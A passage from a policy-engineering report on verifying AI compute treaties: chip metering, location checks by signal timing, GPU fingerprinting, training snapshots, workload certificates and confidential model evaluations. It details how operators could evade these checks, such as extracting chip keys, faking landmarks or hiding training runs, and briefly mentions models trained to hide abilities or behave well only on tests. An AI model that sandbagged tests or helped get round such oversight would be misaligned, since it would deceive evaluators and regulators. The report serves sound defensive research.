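This calculation already affects the drafting. If operators reported once a month, the cluster could cross the limit before the first report arrived. If they reported daily, it could do at most 3.5% of the limit between reports. A cluster of a million chips could do 35% in a day, so its operator would have to report about every two and a half hours to give the same margin. Negotiators might not think to tie the reporting interval to cluster size until an engineer showed them this calculation.

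The remaining questions fall partly to engineers and partly to policy researchers.

| Part of the rule | For engineers | For policy researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Which chips exchanged data, and when? | Do trial runs, restarts and later additions to a model count? |
| The limit | What can a chip count, and how accurately? | How much error is acceptable, and who bears the cost? |
| The report | What data must leave the chip? | Who sees the data, and what else may they use them for? |
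| Violations | Who could tamper with the equipment, and how? | What follows an alarm, or a refusal to cooperate? |

O'Gara and colleagues list things a meter could record, including uses of the chip's arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy, and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). Petrie prefers clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count and harder to falsify than other measures.

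But ticks measure how long a chip worked, and the treaty limits how many operations it did. If the developer's programmers raised the chips' efficiency from 40% to 50% of peak, the same 2.9 million chip-days would yield 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25% over the limit. The treaty's drafters could prevent this by assuming that every chip runs at peak speed. The limit would then be only 1.16 million chip-days, and an honest developer working at 40% would have to stop at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting operations directly would be fairer, but a counter on the floating-point units alone would miss the same work done in whole numbers on the chip's integer units. Engineers can describe these options, but choosing between a rule that lets some developers exceed the limit and one that stops others early is a political decision.

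Defining "one run" is harder. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stop, and train it further a month later with another 3 × 10²⁵. Each job is below the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they exceed it by 20%. Even if a meter measured both jobs perfectly, policy researchers would have to decide whether to add them, and whether to include failed experiments or the computing that another model used to write training examples.

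If policy researchers decide that the treaty should add successive jobs together, the engineers need to give the Verifier a way to link them. The Prover could hand over a hash of the weights at the start and end of each job, and the Verifier could check that each job's starting hash matches the previous job's ending hash. A job that began from already trained weights with no recorded origin would be grounds for an inspection.

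A developer could also split the work between two clusters and declare it as two separate runs. Each cluster would train a copy of the model on different data, and they would regularly average their changes to the weights. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to carry these averages between the clusters. Making each device expensive to break is therefore less reassuring if breaking three of them defeats the check on 100,000 chips.

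How strong the protection must be depends on who might cheat. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification from Aarne and his co-authors that separates operators who would spend little on cheating and fear exposure, those who would spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and those who would spend heavily and not care who found out. Longview thinks that other methods are enough for the first group and that hardware probably can't stop the third. It concentrates on covert cheating, where a high chance of detection may be enough to deter. Engineers therefore can't judge whether a particular lock is good enough until policy researchers tell them which kind of operator the treaty is meant to stop.

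O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip when discussing who sees the data. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while letting government agencies listen if they established their authority to do so. It never came into wide use because of objections to the surveillance and weaknesses in the technology. Better engineering could have fixed the weaknesses, but it probably wouldn't have resolved the objection to giving the government access to calls.

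### A joint research agenda

The paper by O'Gara and colleagues is the clearest attempt to list both kinds of question together. It grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. *Aidan O'Gara*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes him as both a doctoral candidate in Oxford's engineering department and an affiliate of the university's AI Governance Initiative.

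The agenda covers four kinds of mechanism: measuring workloads, checking which chips form a cluster, locating chips, and licensing their use. For each, it describes the current technology, the likely attacks and the open research questions. It reports no new experiments. It is most useful for showing where a policy aim conflicts with how data centres work.

A regulator might want to check that nobody trained a model on instructions for making weapons. In a large training run, engineers often divide the model so that different chips hold different layers, and only the chips with the first layers receive the training text, so a check on a random sample of chips could miss it. O'Gara and colleagues ask how anyone could verify a dataset under these conditions.

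Ordinary breakdowns cause trouble too. The simplest way to stop a buyer from assembling a huge cluster is to seal a fixed set of chips together at the factory. But in a large cluster some chips fail and need replacing, so the seal must allow replacements without allowing extra chips. False alarms cause a similar problem. Even if each chip's tamper sensor gave only one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. If each one wiped the chip's keys, no long training run could finish undisturbed.

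Sometimes two security aims conflict. Locating a chip over the internet requires the chip to answer outside messages, but some developers want to disconnect their most valuable systems from outside networks to prevent theft. Licensing also involves a trade-off. A licence for a small amount of computing lets the issuer cut off a violator sooner, but the operator has to renew it more often. If each chip needed its own weekly licence, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need more than five million licences a year.

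O'Gara and colleagues call how to issue licences primarily a policy question, but add that engineers can widen the options, for instance by designing a system in which several governments must jointly approve each licence. This collaboration is useful because a diplomat who knows that governments can share control over licences will negotiate a different agreement from one who believes that a single party must hold it.

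The agenda assumes that access to large-scale computing should depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations". This fits badly with its aim of supporting agreements between geopolitical competitors, since China would hardly accept hardware built to enforce rules it had no part in making. The agenda's stated purpose is more modest, which is to create tools that governments and developers can choose whether to use. Even optional tools are not quite neutral, because switching on a licensing feature that is already in every chip is much easier for a government than first persuading manufacturers to build it.

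### Does policy writing neglect engineering?

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists have written almost all of the literature on hardware governance. In his view, they refer to on-chip meters and "kill switches" without asking whether anyone could build them, what they would cost, or which attackers they would have to withstand.

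Ansari's own sources make this look exaggerated. His account of on-chip meters relies on a design by Petrie in which each security block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. His discussion of the H100's existing counters comes from RAND, and his estimate of development time comes from Aarne and colleagues. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a worked example of counting FLOP across many accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues published their list of attacks and open problems almost a year before Ansari's paper.

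The complaint is fairer when made about laws and treaty proposals. US export controls depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no technical way to find out. Ansari also discusses a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would rely on tamper-proof chips that halt at a set number of operations. He finds that such proposals depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form strong enough for governance.

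Ansari's method is also limited because he rated the mechanisms from published work, taking the more cautious view when sources disagreed, and did not build or attack any of them himself. Quite a few technical papers now cover these mechanisms, but independent teams have tried to break far fewer actual devices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls training and research that combine engineering and policy "chronically underdeveloped". It made this claim when announcing its own programme to fill the gap, but Milton's estimate of 15 full-time engineers suggests that the claim is broadly right.

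### Building what one recommends

Nearly everyone with the expertise to judge this technology would also benefit if governments funded it. Milton acknowledges this, writing that his company is "talking our own book" but chose the work because it matters. He suggests that AI data centres everywhere may eventually contain verification equipment and that its suppliers could become very valuable. He recommends that the UK government set up a verification team at AISI, offer early grants and consider projects of around £10 million. His company could apply for some of that money, and a favourable government review would help it find customers.

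Academics and think tanks have a milder version of the same interest, since they can use a list of unanswered questions to argue for more grants. Donors also influence what researchers look for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round was for projects "aiming to demonstrate the feasibility" of flexHEGs, which gives applicants little reason to look for proof that the idea can't work. Longview's offer is better in this respect, because it would pay testers either to find vulnerabilities or to show convincingly that a device resists attack.

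Chip makers could also gain from monitoring in ways other than looser export controls. O'Gara and colleagues note that it could help Nvidia stop customers from buying cheaper gaming chips and using them for AI training against its terms of service. A regulator that relied on Nvidia's advice would need to know which features mainly protected Nvidia's prices rather than serving the public.

Public money would reduce the dependence on a few donors and on companies with something to sell. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends that the government back its proposed prototype programme, perhaps on the model of DARPA, the US military's research agency. But a Chinese official would have good reason to distrust a device from an American military programme, even if its designers published the full design. Milton instead proposes joint experiments in which governments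 and companies test the same equipment. His precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams tried out methods for monitoring nuclear tests.

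## Can a chip prove where it is?

A company that exports 1,000 AI chips to Singapore may want evidence a year later that they are still there. The leading proposal is to have a server in a known place send each chip a message over the internet and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

Network researchers have located ordinary computers this way since at least 2004. In 2024, Brass and Aarne worked out a version for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Their version adds proof of which chip answered.

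### Timing a signed reply

Researchers call a server at a known location a landmark. A single check has four steps.

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the private key it received at the factory, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance:

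distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − minimum processing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, and ignore the processing time for now. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,200 km there and back, and the chip must be within 600 km of Singapore. Even from Hainan, a Chinese island about 2,000 km away, a reply would take at least 13.3 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in China. But the 600 km circle also includes most of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra, so the reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore.

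The chip also needs some time to sign. If the Verifier knows that signing takes at least 1 millisecond, it can subtract that time, and the circle shrinks to 450 km. This is risky because an operator who found a way to sign faster could hide up to 150 km of extra distance for each millisecond saved, so the safest assumption is that signing takes no time.

The random number stops the operator from preparing a reply in advance, and tampering with the chip's own clock doesn't help, because the landmark times the exchange. In practice, an ordinary processor in the same server handles the messages and passes on the AI chip's signed answer, so the design has to stop that processor from copying the chip's signing key. Tao Burga of IFP points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the exchange reveals nothing about the chip's work.

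Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres in good conditions, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS cites one attack that cost about $200, and an experiment in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Positioning from phone masts or wifi has similar weaknesses and would require an antenna on the chip. Someone trying to fake a chip's distance from a landmark can easily delay the chip's reply, but can't make it travel faster than light.

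### Why a slow reply proves little

If the reply to Singapore takes 30 milliseconds, the formula allows the chip to be anywhere within 4,500 km, a range that includes Hainan. The chip could still be next door, because internet traffic often takes detours and busy equipment delays it. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

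The operator can also delay the reply deliberately. A slow reply therefore means only that the chip's location is unconfirmed, which is much weaker than evidence that someone smuggled the chip.

IAPS illustrates the difference with real internet timings to a landmark in Osaka. Its calculation uses the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, or two-thirds of the speed in a vacuum. The last column below shows the same calculation with the vacuum speed.

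| Where the chip is | One-way time to Osaka | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes because its circle doesn't reach China. The circle does reach North Korea, but IAPS considers it very unlikely that a chip on that country's poor connections could respond so fast. The chip in Shanghai can't pass, so an investigator would look into it.

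The speed of light in a vacuum is the only limit that nobody can beat. A determined cheat might use radio or laser links, which carry signals faster than glass fiber does. But if the test assumes vacuum speed, the honest owner in Tokyo fails too, since Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. IAPS tried this assumption on real timings and thought that honest chips might fail more than half the time. An agency as small as BIS couldn't investigate that many false alarms.

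Closer landmarks are the obvious remedy. IAPS assumed for its example that Tokyo had none, and a landmark there would probably have solved the problem. A later design memo, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends timing about 20 messages, keeping only the fastest, and flagging a chip only if the readings stay suspicious for hours or days. This deals with temporary congestion but not with a connection that always takes a long route. Since all the chips in a building share the connection, they would all fail the check together.

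The memo also proposes that landmarks time messages among themselves to learn how delay relates to distance in each region, then use a curve that covers about 95% of those measurements. The resulting circles are smaller than those guaranteed by the physical limit on signal speed, but about one honest measurement in twenty would fall outside the curve. An operator with a private fibre line could also make a distant chip look near by sending messages faster than the ordinary internet traffic on which the curve is based. A regulator could reasonably use such estimates to decide where to send inspectors, but it would need the physical limit to tell a court or a treaty partner that a chip could not be in China.

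The landmark network would be cheap by the chip industry's standards. IAPS first thought that several dozen servers, most of them near the borders of restricted countries, would be enough to show that chips were outside those countries. A later IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar estimates that developing the firmware would add less than $1 million.

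### Tests on real chips

US lawmakers have debated making location checks compulsory, but there is little public test data on AI chips. The best-known demonstration used Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, its landmarks were servers rented through Google Cloud Run, so the organisers didn't have to build their own network. Avellar calls the prototype successful but "rudimentary". Neither account reports how accurately it located the chips, so the demonstration is evidence of little more than an H100's ability to take part in such an exchange.

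In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) give actual distances for other Nvidia chips. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and compared internet timings with the location each provider claimed.

Their early attempt shows that faraway landmarks can locate a machine only roughly. They got timings from 30 landmarks for a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

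Alpay and Alpay got much better results with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 devices responded. They discarded one whose reading was physically impossible, and the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the machine was at most 79 km from that device. For an older V100, whose nearest device was farther away, the estimate was within 270 km of the claimed site. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

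The 44 km is the distance between the estimated location and the one the provider claimed. The guaranteed limit is larger, at 79 km if signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or about 118 km if they travel at its speed in a vacuum. The devices contacted an open network port on the B200's server, not the GPU itself. The test shows that timing can locate a server quite well, but other evidence is needed to show that the right GPU was inside.

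Research on locating ordinary computers has found similar margins of error. The design memo cites a European study that used 80 landmarks and had a median error below 100 km, and a US study that achieved comparable precision with 450 landmarks. The US study, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) by Sheng and colleagues, located machines to within 100 km across much of the area it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, which seems fair.

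An error of 100 km is acceptable in the middle of Australia but not in Gdansk, which is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need to receive the chip's reply within 0.67 milliseconds, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The fastest reply in the B200 test took longer. For sites like this, the design memo suggests adding an antenna that receives authenticated satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The owner would have to cooperate with the installation.

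### Recognising a chip without its key

Suppose smugglers move a chip from Singapore to Hainan and leave a small computer behind to answer challenges in its place. The computer can forward each challenge to Hainan and relay the signed reply, but the round trip takes at least 13 milliseconds, and that delay reveals that the chip has moved. If the smugglers have extracted the chip's private key, however, the computer can sign the challenge itself, and the landmark gets a fast, valid reply even though the chip is 2,000 km away.

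Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to remove this dependence on a key. They point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, which protect the key, to resist advanced attacks by someone who physically has the chip. They instead propose identifying each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences. Happel works for TamperSec, one of the companies in the 2024 round of flexHEG grants.

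*DRAWNAPART* (2022) told apart GPUs of the same model by timing their internal units, using only graphics functions available to websites. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two GPUs of the same model whose average memory delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. The pattern of delays across each chip's processing units still differed enough for a classifier to tell the two apart every time, but the test included only those two chips.

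Tee and Happel's program makes a GPU's processing units race to a shared counter. Each unit in turn reads the counter and adds one to it, so the numbers they read show their order of arrival. This order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets random delays and determines which threads take part, so a new seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the program with many seeds before selling the chip and store the results. Later, a landmark would send a seed it hadn't used before, so that the operator couldn't reuse an old answer, and compare the chip's answer with the stored one.

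For their test, Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and two as later checks. The software looked for the stored fingerprint closest to each new one.

With single runs, the method picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). When it used the better match from a pair of runs, it was right every time (interval: 98.5% to 100%). Random guessing among 24 GPUs would be right about 4% of the time. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

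So the "up to 100%" figure is for 24 chips, and the intervals come from repeated runs on those same chips. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more chips and seeds. They also need to check whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes, all of which a chip will go through between the factory and a customer's data centre.

Another limitation is that the accuracy figure only measures how often the closest match out of 24 is correct. A landmark checks for one known chip, so the relevant figure is how often a different chip, or a simulation of the right one, could pass for it. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can calculate the fingerprint quickly enough without the chip.

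Timing is a bigger difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total time to calculate a distance. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or 4,350 km at 150 km per millisecond. That is more than twice the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent, and that an operator might shorten it by overclocking the chip or improving the program, but they don't report how much it varied. Their experiment is therefore good early evidence that a chip can be identified, but not yet that it can be located.

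The factory would also have to run each chip for about an hour and 40 minutes before sale to produce its fingerprints. Weekly checks for five years would use up 260 seeds, and each seed would need eight stored runs of 2.9 seconds. The extra time seems tolerable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, although a larger population of chips would probably require more runs.

Alpay and Alpay combine a GPU fingerprint with internet timing, and argue that this stops an approved chip from answering on behalf of a smuggled one. They put both results in one hashed record, but this doesn't prove that the machine answering the timing messages contained the fingerprinted GPU. Their fingerprint test compared two different GPU models, which are easier to tell apart than two GPUs of the same model, such as two H200s.

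### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already reports on the company's chips from inside customers' data centres. It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge, for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025.

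The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects readings and sends them to an online portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can look for faults or idle chips. The description that Nvidia published with the agent's code lists what it monitors:

- for the GPU: power, temperature, clock speeds, memory, how busy the chip is, and error events;
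- for the server: processor, memory, disk and network use;
- for the software and connections: drivers, Nvidia's CUDA programming software, containers and the fast InfiniBand network.

Location isn't on this list. The portal does group servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. But according to Nvidia's release notes, a test version of the agent has a setting for the zone. A zone typed into a settings file is useful for finding a broken server, but it can't prove where the server is if the operator is willing to lie.

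The claim that the software can locate chips comes from an Nvidia official whom Reuters quoted in December 2025. The official said that the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers would give a sense of a chip's location, with precision comparable to that of other internet-based services (Reuters report, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). A landmark check uses the same physical principle, but the official's comparison suggests a rough estimate for cooperative customers and not a test designed to catch cheats.

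The agent can also request attestation from the GPU, but only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's installation guide. Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, work with Fleet Intelligence but without attestation, so their reports depend more on the honesty of whoever controls the server.

Nvidia has made the agent open source, so outsiders can check what it collects. The company also says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A location check like the one IAPS proposes would be consistent with that claim, since it needs only a signed reply and a clock elsewhere. To turn Fleet Intelligence into such a check, Nvidia would have to tie each timed reply to the GPU's key and publish the margin of error.

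### Chips that don't answer, and chips used from afar

Even a perfect landmark network can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar notes that the method can't follow chips during shipping or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. A smuggler can also keep a stolen chip off the internet.

A regulator with a register of chips can still learn from the ones that don't respond. If an exporter sold 1,000 chips to a data centre and only 700 ever respond, someone has to explain the other 300. They may be spares, or the operator may have disconnected them for security. The check can't locate them, but an inspector can use it to work out which serial numbers to ask about.

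The landmarks are also a possible weak point. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. The danger is greatest where a hostile government can reach the building that houses a landmark. Methods such as the one in *BFT-PoLoc* tolerate some landmarks that send false data, which O'Gara and colleagues consider important. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains a further problem for chips that work out their own location. The operator of a private data centre can set up fake landmarks inside it that answer the chip within a few milliseconds, so the chip has to check the landmarks' signatures as carefully as they check its own.

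IAPS compares location checks to an email spam filter, which is useful even though a skilled sender can get past it. It expects the checks to deter companies that fear exposure and to make smuggling more expensive for states that don't. That would be enough for export control, where the standard of proof is fairly low, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty with a government that could extract keys and take over landmarks.

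Even perfectly accurate location checks would not detect remote use, which is outside the design memo's scope. If a Chinese company rented the chips in Singapore over the internet, the landmark would still receive prompt, correctly signed replies.

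## Can a chip prove what it is computing?

A chip in Singapore responds to a landmark equally fast whether it is training a forbidden model, forecasting the weather or sitting idle. To tell these apart, the Verifier needs evidence about the computation itself. The chip could provide this evidence, because it handles all the code and data and can sign a record of them.

### Shavit's snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an influential early design. During a training run, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, numbers that change after every step. The design saves occasional copies of these weights as fingerprints of the training so far.

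1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights to storage that the Prover controls. If the Prover could predict the moment, it could swap in harmless weights beforehand.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
3. For every model, the Prover keeps a "training transcript", which contains the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
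4. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one.
5. The two parties check that the training in the transcript would have produced the copied weights, for instance by re-running samples of it.

Training is nearly deterministic, so the same data, settings and random seed should give almost the same weights. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could construct a false training transcript that led to the same weights, but he didn't prove it.

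Inspectors would need to visit only a small sample of chips. Suppose the world has 10 million H100s and a treaty limits training runs to 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed, about 49,000 chips could do that much computing in 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have at least one after a month. A chip picked at random from the world's stock would then have a 0.47% chance of holding evidence. Inspecting about 500 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, would give a 90% chance of finding one that does. The calculation applies to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the run crosses the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

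Smaller runs leave evidence on fewer chips, so detecting them takes more inspections. For runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. His inspectors would also check the chips for physical damage, because he assumed that an operator with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security features.

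Shavit presented the scheme as a list of open problems, and later researchers have worked on some of them separately. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses a small mathematical summary of the weights that takes little enough computation to produce at every update. Another aim is to prove that a developer did not use particular data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) deals with older GPUs that have no protected area. In its design, an ordinary processor keeps the evidence in its own protected area and repeats random parts of the GPU's work to check them.

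A purely cryptographic proof of training would remove the need to trust the chip, but some methods for producing one work only for tiny models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness, and builds each step on the last.

### How a current AI chip attests to a program

Current AI servers can extend attestation from the firmware to the program running on top of it. They do this by combining a trusted execution environment with secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting unless an approved party, usually the manufacturer, has signed its system software.

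On a server with recent Nvidia chips, the trusted execution environment covers both an ordinary processor and the GPUs. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions, encrypts the memory of a virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer inside the real one. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the data travelling between the two. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider can check such a machine:

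1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the application.
2. The machine creates a new pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation report. Anything that the outsider encrypts with that key is readable only inside this protected machine.
3. The processor signs the hashes, as in a firmware attestation. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), can confirm that it is a genuine Nvidia chip of the Hopper generation in confidential mode.
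4. The outsider compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends its data only if they match.

A matching hash is useful only if the outsider knows which software produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get the same hash. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

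A valid report shows that a genuine device started with particular software, but not that the software is safe to rely on. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the processor has signed the report. The report also doesn't reveal the program's purpose, since the same training code could produce a translation model or one that helps design toxins, depending on the data.

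The report also covers only the devices that signed it. An operator with 1,000 chips could provide valid reports from 900 and train a forbidden model on the other 100 with confidential mode switched off.

### Following two jobs through a certificate scheme

Baker and colleagues try to close these gaps with "hardware-backed workload certificates". In their scheme, system software that the operator can't secretly replace keeps a record of every job. This requires secure boot that stays on permanently and at least reveals any tampering.

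Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, using 720,000 chip-hours.

1. **Declaration:** The developer loads the job, declares it as training, and marks which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights and the training data. It doesn't have to describe the code, because the system software can see what it loads.
2. **Logging:** The system software records the code, the data, the weights and the identities of the chips taking part. It also checks whether the declaration fits what the chips are doing. In training, for example, chips regularly combine their results to update the weights, so the memory marked as weights should take part in those exchanges.
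3. **Signing:** The chips sign a certificate that this code and data produced a model with a certain hash, using 720,000 chip-hours. They also add one to a counter that the developer can't turn back.
4. **Later checking:** The Verifier asks for all the certificates and a signed reading of the counter. If the counter stands at 42 and the developer hands over 41 certificates, one is missing. The Verifier can also add up the chip-hours and compare them with what the data centre could have supplied.

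The developer then offers the model to customers. It declares this second job as inference and marks the memory that holds the weights and the customers' requests. The new certificate identifies the model that produced the answers. The Verifier compares that model's hash with those on the training certificate and any required safety test. If no training certificate has the same hash, the developer has to explain where the model came from.

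The logging stage is the hardest to get right. A cheating developer could leave the declared model untouched while training another in memory marked as customer data, and send it out disguised as ordinary answers. It could also write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the training data, so the certificate would record a false history for the model. Baker and colleagues suggest checks on how the code is organised and how data move through the cluster, but they consider detecting deliberately hidden models an unsolved problem.

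Part of the scheme already exists. Baker and colleagues cite a limited open-source version from 2023 that can certify which code and data produced a model. But a tool for voluntary certification is much easier to build than a system that ensures every job is certified.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Confidential evaluation is closer to practical use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knew an outside tester's questions could train its model to hide abilities or to behave well only on the test, so the tester may want to keep the questions secret. But the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights.

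In the classic version of this problem, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each would send an encrypted balance only after checking an attestation that a protected machine was running this program.

For an AI test, the developer sends the machine encrypted weights and the tester sends it encrypted questions. The machine runs the test and releases the score. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to very little information, such as "pass" or "fail", to stop the tester from using its questions to extract the model.

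The millionaires can both read the whole program, but a developer's code for running its model may be a trade secret, and so may the tester's scoring method. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The tester can then be fairly confident that the developer's hidden code can't send the questions out of the machine.

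*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to give the model's later users an assurance like the one IFP proposed for regulators. The protected machine that serves the model checks that the model's hash matches the one on the signed test result, and it signs every answer. The user can then verify that the answer came from the tested model and not from a cheaper or less cautious replacement.

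### Demonstrations and their cost

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried a confidential evaluation of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using five test items. Later demonstrations were larger. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much Nvidia's confidential mode slows inference and training, but did not include a confidential evaluation.

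| Demonstration | Hardware | What ran | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues, June 2025 | Four ordinary processor cores in Amazon's cloud | Llama-3.1-8B in compressed form, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | 2.2 times the price per word-piece of unprotected processors, and about 48 times that of an unprotected GPU |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One server with eight Nvidia B200s | Inference on several models, and training of two models with roughly 40 billion weights each | 1–3% for well-configured inference, 10–13% for training |
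| Trask and colleagues, November 2026 | One Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret safety prompts | Not measured; they cite Nvidia's 2023 figure of less than 5% |

Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but according to their price table, that figure is for *unprotected* ordinary processors. The protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running the model without a GPU. The compression also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

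Asad and Grunseid ran each job on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. The GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower with it on. The delay came from communication, because the ordinary processor needed 15.7 microseconds to send an encrypted instruction to the GPU, up from 3.45 with the mode off. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions, the slowdown fell to 4%. Popular inference software with its standard settings was 30–40% slower, so operators would have to configure it carefully to get the 1–3% figure.

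Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results. A 100-day run would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer, which a developer in a race would notice. Asad and Grunseid tested only speed and assumed that the security works. They work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of protection, so an independent team should repeat the measurements.

The Gemini test is the closest of the three to a real audit, because a company put a proprietary model on the machine and outsiders brought secret questions. Some came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, which held a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

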